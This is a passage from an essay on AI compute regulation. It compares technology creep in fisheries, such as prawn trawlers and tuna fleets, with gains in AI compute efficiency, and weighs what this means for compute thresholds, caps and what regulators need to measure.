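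Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August.

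The Commission can revise the threshold on its own through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. An internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold.

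The EU did amend the Act itself in 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing, attributes the amendments to problems such as missing technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The Commission's hesitation over the threshold shows that a regulator may not use its power to revise a number, even when governments and experts agree that the number is out of date.

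In this debate, an "out of date" threshold is one that has become too low, whereas Aguirre and the MIRI researchers expect their ceilings to become too high. Both can be right, because thresholds and ceilings have different purposes. A threshold meant to single out the most advanced models has to rise as developers use more computation, while a ceiling meant to keep AI below a certain level of ability has to fall as developers get more from each operation.

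American politicians are having a similar argument. A bill drafted by the AI company Anthropic would treat models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Leading models use about a hundred times that much computation. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the rules would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and favour large companies, which can more easily afford to comply.

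Sacks is right that a fixed threshold will cover more companies as computation gets cheaper. Whether it should cover them depends on the bill's purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants federal legislation partly because of the danger of biological attacks, and a model doesn't become less useful to an attacker when someone else builds a better one. The EU set its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023. If efficiency triples each year, that much computation achieved about as much in April 2026 as 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP had two and a half years earlier, so by that measure the threshold has become too lenient.

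A mistake in a duty threshold is also less serious than a mistake in a ceiling. If the threshold is too low, some developers do unnecessary tests and paperwork. A ceiling that is too low forbids useful work, and one that is too high may permit the system it was supposed to prevent.

### The case for and against counting computation

Computation is a practical unit to limit because it depends on scarce physical equipment, which can't be copied the way a finished model can. ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes the machines that print the circuits on advanced AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan produces most of the chips. Fishery regulators have to watch thousands of boats and harbours, whereas AI regulators could start with a handful of companies. AI regulators can also apply a limit before training begins.

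Some of the inspection may eventually be built into the chips. Aguirre describes hardware that would perform a licensed number of operations and then stop until it received new permission. Developers could also produce cryptographic proof of how much computation they had used, which would be much more reliable than a skipper's logbook. But the MIRI researchers consider the security features of current chips too limited to rely on, and would begin with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips. A regulator can check a chip count by visiting a building, but to check the number of operations, they must also know what the chips were doing.

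The main objection is that computation measures danger only indirectly. Aguirre calls it a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. The measure is especially poor for specialised systems. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human can, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4. A ceiling low enough to stop a dangerous specialised model could also forbid much harmless work.

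Counting computation also becomes more intrusive over time. As chips get faster, a limit in FLOP/s applies to smaller clusters and eventually to single machines, whose owners can reasonably object to being monitored. Raising the limit would spare them but permit more powerful AI. Aguirre accepts in *How can we ensure AI safety going forward?*, on the essay's companion website, that rules based on computation "won't work forever". According to the essay, regulators may eventually have to base their rules on risk or capability.

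## Measuring how fast fishing becomes more efficient

A regulator who wants to offset technological creep has to know how fast it is happening. Catch records alone can't show this, because catch per unit of effort (CPUE) depends on both catchability (q) and the density of fish (D). If crews land 10% more prawns a day than they did last year, their boats may have become 10% better at catching prawns, or the sea may hold 10% more of them. To tell which, fisheries scientists need other information, such as which boats have a new device, which boats are new to the fleet, or how many fish a research vessel catches.

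### Comparing boats with different equipment

Two boats that fish the same ground in the same month face the same density of prawns. If boats with a certain device consistently catch more than boats without it, the device is probably the reason. Analysts make many such comparisons at once with a regression of this form:

log(catch) = abundance in that area, month and year + effects of the boat and its gear + effect of the device + chance

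Because the equation uses logarithms, each effect changes the catch by a percentage.

Robins, at the Australian research agency CSIRO, used this method in the mid-1990s to find out how satellite navigation had affected catches in the Northern Prawn Fishery. A GPS receiver gives the boat's position and a plotter shows it on a chart, so the skipper can return to a productive patch and trawl closer to reefs. Robins compared monthly catches from the tiger prawn seasons of 1988 to 1992, allowed for each boat's length and headrope, and worked out how many years each skipper had used a plotter.

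A boat with GPS alone had 4% more fishing power than a boat without it. The advantage for a boat that also had a plotter was 7% in the skipper's first year of using one, 9% in the second and 12% from the third. The fleet's overall gain in fishing power grew from 0.5% in 1988 to 9.6% in 1992. Robins calculated that the eventual 12% gain was equivalent to adding 15 boats to a fleet of 126.

That estimate is probably too low, because skippers without GPS could follow boats that had it, which raised the catches Robins used as the baseline. The fishers guessed that the equipment had improved their fishing power by 5% to 75%, with most guesses between 10% and 40%.

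The study's timing also mattered, because Robins needed to compare boats with and without GPS. About a third of the boats had it in 1989, and 99% had it by 1992. If a whole fleet adopts a device within a season, analysts can't distinguish its effect from that of a good year for prawns.

A regression can only measure the effect of equipment that somebody has recorded. Mahévas, Vermard and colleagues (2011), in *An investigation of human vs. technology-induced variation in catchability*, studied seven European fleets and found that adding details missing from routine records significantly improved their models of how catch rates relate to fishing power. These details included the length of the headrope, the type of rope along the bottom of the net and the weight of the boards that hold the net open. The researchers had to interview owners face to face to collect them, and had gear details for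 only 38 trawlers in a French fleet of 311. Because this method misses improvements that nobody records, it usually understates creep.

The best-known early estimate for the prawn fishery had this problem. Buckworth estimated that fishing power rose 5% a year between 1979 and 1986, but counted only longer headropes and stronger engines. Robins reports this figure and also derives it from a longer period, 1970 to 1986, when effective effort rose about tenfold while nominal effort "increased 430%". Those numbers imply that fishing power rose about 4% a year if nominal effort rose by 430%, or 5.4% if it rose to 430% of its starting level. Stock assessments in the mid-1990s used 5%, and Robins recommended keeping it because GPS was only one of many improvements.

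### Half a century of prawn trawling

Australian scientists have since extended the record to 2021. In *Revision of the Northern Prawn Trawl Fishery fishing power data series*, Parker, Deng and colleagues (2023) reviewed the record's method and found that estimated fishing power had risen sixfold since 1970, an average of 3.6% a year.

About half of the increase comes from boats sweeping the seabed faster with their nets, which an engineering model calculates from yearly gear surveys. This swept-area index has risen by 32% since 2008. The share of boats towing four nets instead of two went from 28% to 96%, average engine power rose from 378 to 450 kilowatts by 2022, and owners switched to netting made of thinner twine, which probably reduces drag.

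Owners often made several of these changes together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. A 2005 engineering study predicted that switching from two nets to four would raise the catch by 10% to 16% if boats kept the same trawling speed, and by up to 26% if they kept the same engine power. Parker and colleagues found that both speed and power had changed, so they think the real gain was probably larger.

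The sixfold figure depends partly on judgement. Boats in this fishery usually adopt a new device within about three years of its arrival, so a regression may not separate the device's effect from a change in prawn numbers. The scientists who built the model therefore fixed the effects of autopilots, radar and early echo-sounders in advance, after consulting the industry, instead of estimating them from the catch data. When they tested both approaches, fixing the effects always produced higher estimates of fishing power than fitting them to the data.

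Parker and colleagues suggest re-estimating these effects with newer statistical methods. They also question whether a device that gave boats an advantage decades ago should count for as much today. News of gear changes takes time to reach the scientists, so they leave out the latest two years of catches when they fit the model, and the estimates always lag somewhat behind changes in the fleet.

### Identifying each boat

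Where nobody has recorded the equipment, analysts can still use a boat's identity, such as its radio callsign. They give each boat its own constant in the regression, which measures how well it catches fish compared with the others. Then they calculate the trend in catch rates with and without these constants. The difference between the two trends shows how much more efficient the fleet became as better boats replaced worse ones.

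Suppose ten boats each catch one tonne a day. Five of them leave, and the five that replace them catch 1.4 tonnes each. The average catch rises by 20%, and the analyst uses the boat constants to correctly attribute the rise to the new boats. Suppose instead that all ten boats stay and their owners install sonar that raises every catch by 20%. The boat constants don't change, so the analyst wrongly concludes that there are 20% more fish.

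Hoyle and a colleague used this method on Japanese tuna longliners in the western Pacific. Each boat sets a line carrying 3,000 to 4,000 baited hooks, and fishing effort is the number of hooks set. As better boats replaced worse ones, fishing power rose by 0.38% a year for bigeye tuna and 0.98% for yellowfin. In the core of the fishery near the equator, the rates were 0.62% and 1.3%.

These rates are averages over 1952 to 2010, but the analysis included boat identities only from 1976. Hoyle later recalculated them using only the years in which the method could detect a change in efficiency. This raised the lowest rate from 0.38% to 0.65% and the highest from 1.3% to 2.23%. Much of the spread between 0.4% and 2.2% therefore comes from the choice of species, area and averaging period, not from disagreement about the catches.

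Hoyle thinks replacing boats probably accounts for less than half of the total improvement. Owners also upgrade boats they already have, skippers learn, and satellite data improve for everyone. But the method can also overestimate the improvement. If newer boats target yellowfin more than the boats they replaced did, the fleet's fishing power for yellowfin appears to rise even if the boats are no better at catching tuna.

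### Comparing the fleet with a research survey

Hoyle considers comparison with an independent baseline the best method available. Ideally, the baseline is a research vessel that fishes in the same way every year. Both the fleet and the research vessel catch more when there are more fish, so dividing one catch rate by the other removes the density of fish from the equation:

fleet CPUE / survey CPUE = (q_fleet × D) / (q_survey × D) = q_fleet / q_survey

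If the survey's catchability stays constant, any trend in this ratio is a trend in the fleet's catchability, whether the improvement came from a recorded device, an upgrade or a better skipper.

The drawback is that surveys make relatively few hauls, so their results are noisy. If the fleet's catch rate stays level for ten years while the survey's falls from 50 fish per haul to 40, the fleet's catchability has risen by 25%, or about 2.3% a year. But if the final survey figure is off by 10% in either direction, the estimate could be anywhere from 1.3% to 3.3% a year. Using the surveys from the years in between narrows this range, though it may still be too wide for a regulator who has to choose between a 1% cut and a 3% cut.

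Marchal, Ulrich and colleagues (2002), in *A comparison of three indices of fishing power on some demersal fisheries*, tried the method on Danish, Dutch, English and Norwegian fleets in the North Sea. They matched commercial catches with survey catches from the same grid square and quarter of the year. They also estimated fishing power from the fishing mortality calculated in stock assessments and, separately, by comparing each boat with a group of boats whose catch rates had stayed fairly stable.

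All three methods showed that boats with stronger engines had more fishing power, but the methods agreed less on how fishing power had changed from year to year. Some fleets became better at catching one species while staying the same or getting worse at catching another. Marchal and colleagues suggest that skippers in these fleets may have changed which fish they pursued.

A comparison with a survey can also include changes that aren't creep. If fish move towards the fleet's fishing grounds, the fleet's catch rate rises faster than the survey's even if the boats haven't improved. Marchal and colleagues had to assume that such movements were small compared with changes in fishing power.

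Most tuna fisheries have no independent survey, so scientists have compared one type of fishing with another. Purse seiners surround a school of tuna with a wall of netting and close it at the bottom. They may look for free-swimming schools or for tuna that gather under floating objects, many of which the crews put there themselves. Hoyle collected several estimates of how much faster purse seiners improved than the boats serving as the baseline:

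| Purse-seine fishery | Baseline | Extra improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Indian Ocean, floating objects | Longliners, yellowfin assessment | 1.25% |
| Indian Ocean, floating objects | Longliners, bigeye assessment | 4.1% |
| Indian Ocean, free schools | Longliners, adult yellowfin | 3.15% |
| Western Pacific near the equator, floating objects | Mainly Japanese pole-and-line boats | 2.1% to 3.5% |
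| Western Pacific near the equator, free schools | Mainly Japanese pole-and-line boats | 1.3% to 2.2% |

The estimates of 1.25% and 4.1% cover the same purse seiners and use the same effort figures. They differ only in the species, and therefore in the stock assessment that supplied the baseline. The fleet may have improved more at catching bigeye, or one of the assessments may be wrong about the stock's history.

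All of these figures also leave out improvement in the baseline boats, so if longliners became better too, purse seiners improved by more than the table shows. Hoyle allows for this by adding between 0.25 and 0.75 percentage points to the estimates for floating objects in the Indian Ocean, and recommends testing rates from 1.5% to 4.85% a year. Over twenty years, the lowest rate raises fishing power by 35% and the highest by 158%.

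### Why longer studies report slower creep

In 2019, Palomares and Daniel Pauly compiled 51 estimates of creep from many fisheries. Most lie between 2% and 4% a year, according to Hoyle, and the University of British Columbia puts the average at about 2%. An earlier review by Eigaard and colleagues found a mean of 3.2%.

Palomares and Pauly noticed that studies covering more years tend to report slower creep, and described the pattern with a formula:

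rate = 13.8 × years^−0.511

The formula gives the rate in percent per year. For a 10-year study, 10^−0.511 is about 0.308, and multiplying by 13.8 gives 4.3%. For a 100-year study, the rate is 1.3%. Because the exponent is close to minus one half, the formula gives about half the rate for a study four times as long. It gives 3.2% for studies of about 17 years and 2% for studies of about 44 years, so two reviews could report different averages simply because one includes longer studies.

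Palomares and Pauly suggest that researchers usually measure creep just after an effective new device arrives. The GPS study shows how this timing could exaggerate the long-term rate. Between 1988 and 1992, satellite navigation raised the prawn fleet's fishing power by about 2.2% a year. Extending that rate for twenty years would imply a gain of 54%, but Robins expected the gain to reach only about 12% once every skipper had three years' experience with a plotter. Spread over twenty years, 12% is less than 0.6% a year. Other inventions would add to that gain, but they might not arrive as quickly or help as much.

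The researchers Kim Scherrer and Eric Galbraith replied that long studies report slow creep partly because they miss more of it. According to Hoyle's account, long studies tend to leave out equipment added to existing boats and the knowledge crews build up. Both explanations may be right, in which case short studies overstate the long-term rate, long studies understate it, and the true rate over a century is above the formula's 1.3%.

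The Northern Prawn Fishery gives some support to this reply. For a study of 51 years, the formula gives 1.9% a year, which would multiply fishing power by about two and a half. Parker and colleagues report a sixfold increase over that period in this fishery, which has unusually detailed gear records. But it is only one fishery, and the effects that scientists fixed in advance may have exaggerated the increase.

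The university's announcement presents the formula as a way for managers to estimate creep easily and precisely. That seems too strong, because the formula describes a pattern among published studies, not the history of any fleet. If it did describe a fleet's history, fishing power would rise by 52% in the first decade and only 19% in the second. But the starting year is arbitrary, so two analysts who started counting ten years apart would predict different increases for the same decade, one 19% and the other 52%.

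The highest of the long-term estimates comes from hindcasting, in which researchers run a model of the past and look for the rate that best reproduces what happened. Galbraith and colleagues (2017) used a model of the world's fisheries and found that creep of 5% a year best explained how catches changed during the twentieth century. The model simulates how fish grow, which depends on sea temperature and the supply of plankton, and how fishers fish more when it is profitable. Scherrer and Galbraith (2020), in *Regulation strength and technology creep play key roles in global long-term projections*, used the same model and rate to project catches to 2100.

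Hindcasting doesn't require records of equipment, but whatever the model leaves out can end up in the estimate. The model held fish prices and the cost of fishing constant. If higher prices or cheaper fuel encouraged more fishing in reality, the model could reproduce the extra catch only through faster creep. The 5% estimate also includes switches to more efficient fishing methods, as Hoyle points out, so it is probably too high for a regulator dealing with a single type of boat. Over a century, the other long-term estimate, 1.3% a year, multiplies fishing power by less than four, while 5% multiplies it by about 130.

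Even if an average rate of creep is correct for the past, it may be wrong for the next decade. Hoyle notes that technologies that depend on software tend to improve fastest, and suspects that creep has sped up as crews have come to rely on satellite data and better communications.

### Why experts disagree about the same fleet

In 2020, scientists advising the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission assessed the stock of skipjack tuna, partly using the catch rates of European purse seiners fishing around floating objects. Some of the scientists thought these catch rates needed no correction for creep, and others wanted a correction of at least 1.25% a year. If creep had been running at 1.25% a year since 1995, a given catch rate in 2019 would indicate about a quarter fewer fish than if there had been no creep.

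The analysts had already standardised the catch rates by using a regression to remove the effects of known differences between boats. Those who favoured 0% argued that this should have removed any creep. They also pointed out that nearly all Spanish boats had been using floating objects with built-in echo-sounders since 2013, and that the technology hadn't improved since about 2014. Crews were also putting out fewer floating objects per boat. An index of abundance based on the echo-sounders showed a similar recent rise, which suggested that there really were more skipjack.

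Their opponents replied that the standardised catch rates were almost the same as the raw ones despite decades of new technology, which they thought meant the regression had failed to remove the creep. They also objected to using the set as the unit of effort. Crews would not set the net without first detecting fish on an echo-sounder, so catch per set is a poor measure of how hard the fish were to find. And in studies of French boats, echo-sounders had raised the catch per set by about 10%.

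The longliners also served as a check. If the purse seiners had not improved, longliners would have had to become steadily worse at catching tuna for decades for the bigeye and yellowfin assessments to be right. That is hard to believe, since longliners acquired better lines, navigation and satellite data over the same period.

The scientists did not reach agreement, and the assessment included models with both rates. The 2023 assessment did the same.

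The case for some creep over the whole period seems stronger. But the two groups were partly talking about different years. Those who favoured 0% mostly cited developments since 2013, while their opponents relied on trends going back to the 1990s. Creep could have been fast while boats were adopting echo-sounders and slow once nearly all of them had one. A single yearly rate can't describe both periods, and someone who needs a rate for the next few years may reasonably give more weight to the recent period.

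Scientists can also disagree because a change that makes a fleet better at catching one species may make it worse at catching another. Hoyle cites estimates that bait changes roughly doubled Japanese longliners' ability to catch bigeye but halved their ability to catch yellowfin. These estimates are very uncertain, but they show that a fleet fishing for several species has no single rate of creep.

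Catchability may also fall at times. Fish can learn to avoid hooks, and fishing removes the boldest ones first, so those that remain may be harder to catch. When longline fishing began in the 1950s, catch rates fell further than the modest catches could explain, perhaps partly because of these changes in the fish. Owners have also replaced experienced Japanese crews with cheaper, less experienced ones. Researchers rarely have the data to measure these effects, so how much to subtract for them is largely a matter of judgement.

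The choice of creep rate can change the advice regulators receive. In a 2022 assessment of Indian Ocean bigeye, assuming 1% creep in longline catch rates reduced the estimated stock from 27% of its unfished size to 17%. Hoyle says awareness of such consequences is a barrier to including creep in assessments. Adding creep can also make a model's results implausible, and analysts may then conclude that the creep estimate is wrong. Hoyle warns against this conclusion, because the error may be in another assumption, such as how quickly the stock replaces the fish it loses.

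As of 2024, the organisations that manage tuna fishing assumed quite different rates of creep. Scientists assessing southern bluefin tuna had assumed 0.5% a year since at least 2005. In the eastern Pacific, the 2024 bigeye assessment included models with 0%, 1% and 2%. Most other assessments of tropical tuna assumed no creep in longline catch rates, which Hoyle considers rarely plausible. Hoyle recommends testing a range of rates, including 0.5% to 1.5% a year for longliners on top of any gains from replacing old boats. Since 1979, 0.5% a year would have raised longliners' fishing power by about 25%, and 1.5% a year by 93%.

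## Measuring how fast computation becomes more productive

Published estimates of how fast AI becomes more efficient range from no gain to a thousandfold gain a year. They differ largely because analysts measure different things, some of which would not make a cap on the number of operations less restrictive.

### Falling prices

The price of having an AI model do a task is the product of two quantities:

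price per task = operations per task × price per operation

The price of an operation depends on chips, electricity and the seller's profit margin. Suppose the price of translating a contract falls from 10 cents to 2 cents in a year. Cheaper chips and electricity lower it to 5 cents, a smaller profit margin lowers it to 4 cents, and a better model that needs half as many operations lowers it to 2 cents. The price has fallen fivefold, but a company under an inference rate cap can translate only twice as many contracts as before.

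The research group Epoch AI has the newest estimate of the fall in price, which averages about 13-fold a year, or 47% a quarter. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, explain that Epoch looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. The price fell more slowly for games and puzzles (7- to 10-fold a year) than for mathematics (16- to 19-fold).

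Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for 30 cents a question. Within 18 months, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall is shrinking profit, which has no effect on a cap measured in operations. Nils Lehr, commenting on the article, pointed out that AI companies also sell at a loss, so prices may fall partly because investors pay more of the bill.

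Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate the operations from the rest. They collected prices from April 2024 to October 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens, or short chunks of text, that each model read and wrote during a benchmark. Then they fitted an equation of this form:

log(price of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × time

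Here β₂ is the price trend among models that perform equally well. Among the models with the best combinations of price and score, the price fell 5- to 10-fold a year. The researchers repeated the analysis with open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, so competition should keep their price close to the cost of running them. After the researchers also divided out the fall in chip prices, the remaining decline was about threefold a year.

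That is probably the closest published figure to a fall in operations per task, but it is still indirect. If operators learn to keep their chips busier, the price falls even though each task takes as many operations as before. The rate also varied widely around the average. Before any adjustment, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores on the science exam and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. For software engineering, the researchers had only 21 data points, too few to rule out the possibility of no progress.

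Some of the efficiency in running models also comes from spending more on training them. Developers train smaller models for much longer than they would if they cared only about training costs, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, say that for this reason developers of leading models train them up to a hundred times more than would be most economical for training alone. A developer under a training compute cap would have less room to do this, so operations per task might fall more slowly than they do now.

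A broader price index shows prices falling much more slowly than Epoch's does. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined about 21,000 prices for 3,208 models with benchmark scores. Each year, the price of a given model fell by about 10% and the price of a given quality fell by about half. Zhu followed the whole market, while Epoch followed only the cheapest way to reach each score, which probably explains much of the difference. Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because customers had moved to reasoning models, whose higher token use per task outweighed the lower price per token. A regulator who looked only at the price per task might wrongly conclude that efficiency had stopped improving.

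Measuring chips by their rated speed can cause a different error. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity in arithmetic operations grew 2.6-fold. Epoch's new index of chip performance accounts for memory and the links between chips, which often limit how fast a model runs. Each unit of rated speed therefore supported about 1.8 times as much work as a year earlier. This improvement lets a company do more work under an inference rate cap that counts the rated speed of its chips, but not under one that counts the operations they actually perform.

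### OpenAI's loss data

Some of the newest evidence on training comes from developers' own records. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage they call pretraining. The pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published this loss for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's code that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

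This doesn't mean that compute efficiency is rising seven times as fast as before. The loss also falls when a developer uses the same methods with more operations. With fixed methods, the part of the loss that training can remove follows a scaling law:

removable loss = k × C⁻ᵅ

Here C is the number of operations and k is a constant. Researchers at MIT measured an exponent α of 0.093 for a small modern model. At that value, tripling the operations lowers the removable loss by about 10%. If a developer triples its operations and its removable loss falls by 10%, its methods haven't improved. If the loss falls by 10% with the same number of operations, compute efficiency has tripled. A regulator can't tell which happened from a chart of loss against release dates.

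The change of pace in 2026 may also reflect a backlog of research being put to use. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once, in larger training runs. gw presents this as the default explanation, not as an established fact. It is plausible, and if it is right, the recent rate is a poor guide to the next few years, just as the first years of satellite navigation were a poor guide to later years for the prawn fleet. The two fitted lines imply an average fall of roughly 0.05 a year over the whole period, about a third of the recent rate.

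Loss can also fail to reflect progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models became far more capable in that time, mainly through later stages of training and reasoning. A regulator who measured creep by pretraining loss would have found very little creep.

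Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. By one estimate, the change to reasoning models helped as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, though these models also need far more computation to run.

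Mowshowitz raises two further doubts about OpenAI's figures. The sample of code was small, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens, which may have affected the scores. A model with longer tokens predicts more text at each step, so its loss per token can be higher even if it predicts the text equally well. Measuring loss per character would remove most of this problem.

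### Estimates of progress in training

For some years, the standard estimate was that the operations needed to train a model to a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell 2.83-fold a year. Ho and colleagues derived it in 2024 from hundreds of published language models, and put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. They estimated how much of the improvement the growth in operations could explain and attributed the rest to better methods. This approach can overstate the contribution of better methods if developers with more computation also tended to use them. One critic thought that correcting for this overstatement might reduce the total gain about tenfold.

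Researchers can also test the methods directly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed innovations one at a time from a small modern language model and measured how many more operations it then needed to reach the same loss. Most innovations saved less than half of the operations. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted total of 21.7-fold, but the measured gain from all the innovations together was only 7.9-fold because their effects partly overlapped. The total was still less than a hundredfold after the researchers included published estimates for improvements they had not tested, such as better data.

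To explain the rest, Gundlach and colleagues compared designs at several sizes and extrapolated the results to the training runs of 2023. They estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The older estimate of 22,000-fold over the same eleven years is about 2.5-fold a year, so the gap between the two is smaller than it would be with the often-quoted 2.83. They think better data, many small innovations or errors in their extrapolation could explain the remaining gap.

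Patel and Han measured the contribution of data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text, then trained small models with different combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better text cut the operations needed for a given test score 12-fold, and better recipes cut them 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Patel and Han warn that larger models may benefit less from carefully filtered text, because they have the capacity to learn from worse text too.

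| What fell | Period | Fall per year | Would it loosen a cap in operations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a given benchmark score (Roodman and Bye) | 2021–2026 | 13-fold | Only in part |
| The same for open-weight models, without the fall in chip prices (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2024–2025 | About 3-fold | Mostly, for running models |
| Training operations for a given loss (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | Yes |
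| Training operations for a given test score, small models (Patel and Han) | 2019–2025 | 1.9-fold | Yes |

The evidence for training therefore supports a rate of two- to threefold a year better than it supports 13-fold. Neither training estimate includes reinforcement learning or methods that developers keep secret, so the rate at the leading companies could well be higher. The remaining uncertainty matters because the gains compound. After five years, a fixed cap on computation would allow the equivalent of 32 times as much computation if productivity doubled each year, and 243 times as much if it tripled.

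### Gains that depend on scale

Some improvements in AI methods help large training runs much more than small ones, whereas a better hook may help a small boat about as much as a large one. Gundlach and colleagues describe this by treating the gain from a new method as a function f(C), where a developer using the new method needs only C/f(C) operations to match what the old method achieves with C operations. One number can describe the improvement if f is the same for every C, but not if f grows with C.

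Gundlach and colleagues' main example is the transformer, for which the MIRI draft cites a single sevenfold gain. They trained small transformers and small LSTMs, the design that came before, and compared how the losses fell with more operations. The transformer needed 7.9 times fewer operations to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times fewer to reach a lower loss, which takes more training. The estimated gain was 77-fold at the scale of training runs in 2017 and 352-fold at the scale of 2023, about 10²² FLOP.

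The last figure is uncertain because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and a small error in either scaling law grows when researchers extend the law far beyond that size. The researchers also had little published advice on training large LSTMs, and better settings might have narrowed the gap. But the difference in slope was already visible in the models they trained.

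The other large gain that depended on scale came from dividing computation better between making a model bigger and giving it more text. At the scale of 2023, this was a 3.7-fold gain. Together with the transformer, it accounts for 88% of the total gain in logarithmic terms.

The same cap correction may therefore not suit every system. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a method that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP and 4-fold in one of 10²⁵. If the gain grows by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in computation, it is about 1.8-fold at 10²² FLOP and 3.1-fold at 10²⁴, the two thresholds in the MIRI draft. A regulator who measured the gain at 10²⁵ FLOP and cut both thresholds fourfold would cut the lower one by more than twice the factor the method justified.

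*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) has an extreme version of the idea. Analysts usually assume that capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training computation. In the extreme version it equals

min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. With T capped at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it to 20 adds nothing. Real methods don't behave this neatly. The paper also allows that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because they expected ever more computation, in which case a cap might redirect their work.

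The choice of baseline can change the measured rate even more than the choice of scale. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers that use only part of the model for each token. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold, a growth rate of zero. The advantage over LSTMs grows only because the training runs get larger, not because anyone invents anything new, and a fixed cap on training compute would prevent that growth. The appropriate baseline under a cap is the best method available when the cap took effect, and the appropriate scale is the capped number of operations.

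### What a regulator would need to know

In one respect, progress is easier to measure in AI than in fishing. Fisheries scientists can't test a modern net on the fish stock of 1990, but AI researchers can train an old design and a new one on the same text and give both the same test. Kleiven and colleagues made a similar comparison when they hauled old and new lobster traps side by side.

However, tests become less useful over time. Once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, further improvement doesn't show in the score, and replacing the test breaks the series of comparable scores. Questions also leak into training data, so a model may have seen the answers. When Zhu excluded benchmarks suspected of this, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the yearly change in the price index moved by 0.49 log points, a factor of about 1.6. A benchmark can therefore rank models correctly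 and still give a badly wrong rate of progress. A regulator would do better to keep its tests secret and hold enough hard questions in reserve to last several years.

Secrecy about methods is harder to overcome. A better training method may leave no outward sign, unlike a second net, which an inspector can see on deck. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that a leading company may keep its data and innovations from spreading to the rest of the industry. Experiments with published methods would then miss part of the progress, as early estimates for the prawn fishery did when they counted only nets and engines. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's loss figures shows competitors more clearly where the company stands, and Kaplan says developers rarely share such data.

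For each large training run, a regulator would need the number of operations used in every stage, including data preparation and reinforcement learning, as well as the loss per character on a common sample of text and the scores on the secret tests. For models in use, it would need the number of operations per completed task at a given level of performance. The regulator could not work out that number from prices without guessing at profit margins and chip costs.

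The regulator would also need comparisons between current methods and those of the base year, at several sizes up to the cap. Small comparisons take little computation but can miss gains that depend on scale. Davidson thinks AI companies probably measure their own algorithmic progress every few months, and wants them to publish the results. If they do measure it, much of the information may already exist. But if a company expects a fast measured rate to lower its cap, it has a reason to make its new methods look unimpressive, so the regulator should be able to repeat some of the comparisons itself.

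All of this information would have to be available quickly. When fishing efficiency grows 3.6% a year, the prawn fishery's estimates, which lag by two years, miss a gain of about 7%. If compute efficiency triples every year, two-year-old figures understate it by a factor of nine.

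## Lowering the limit each year to offset the gains

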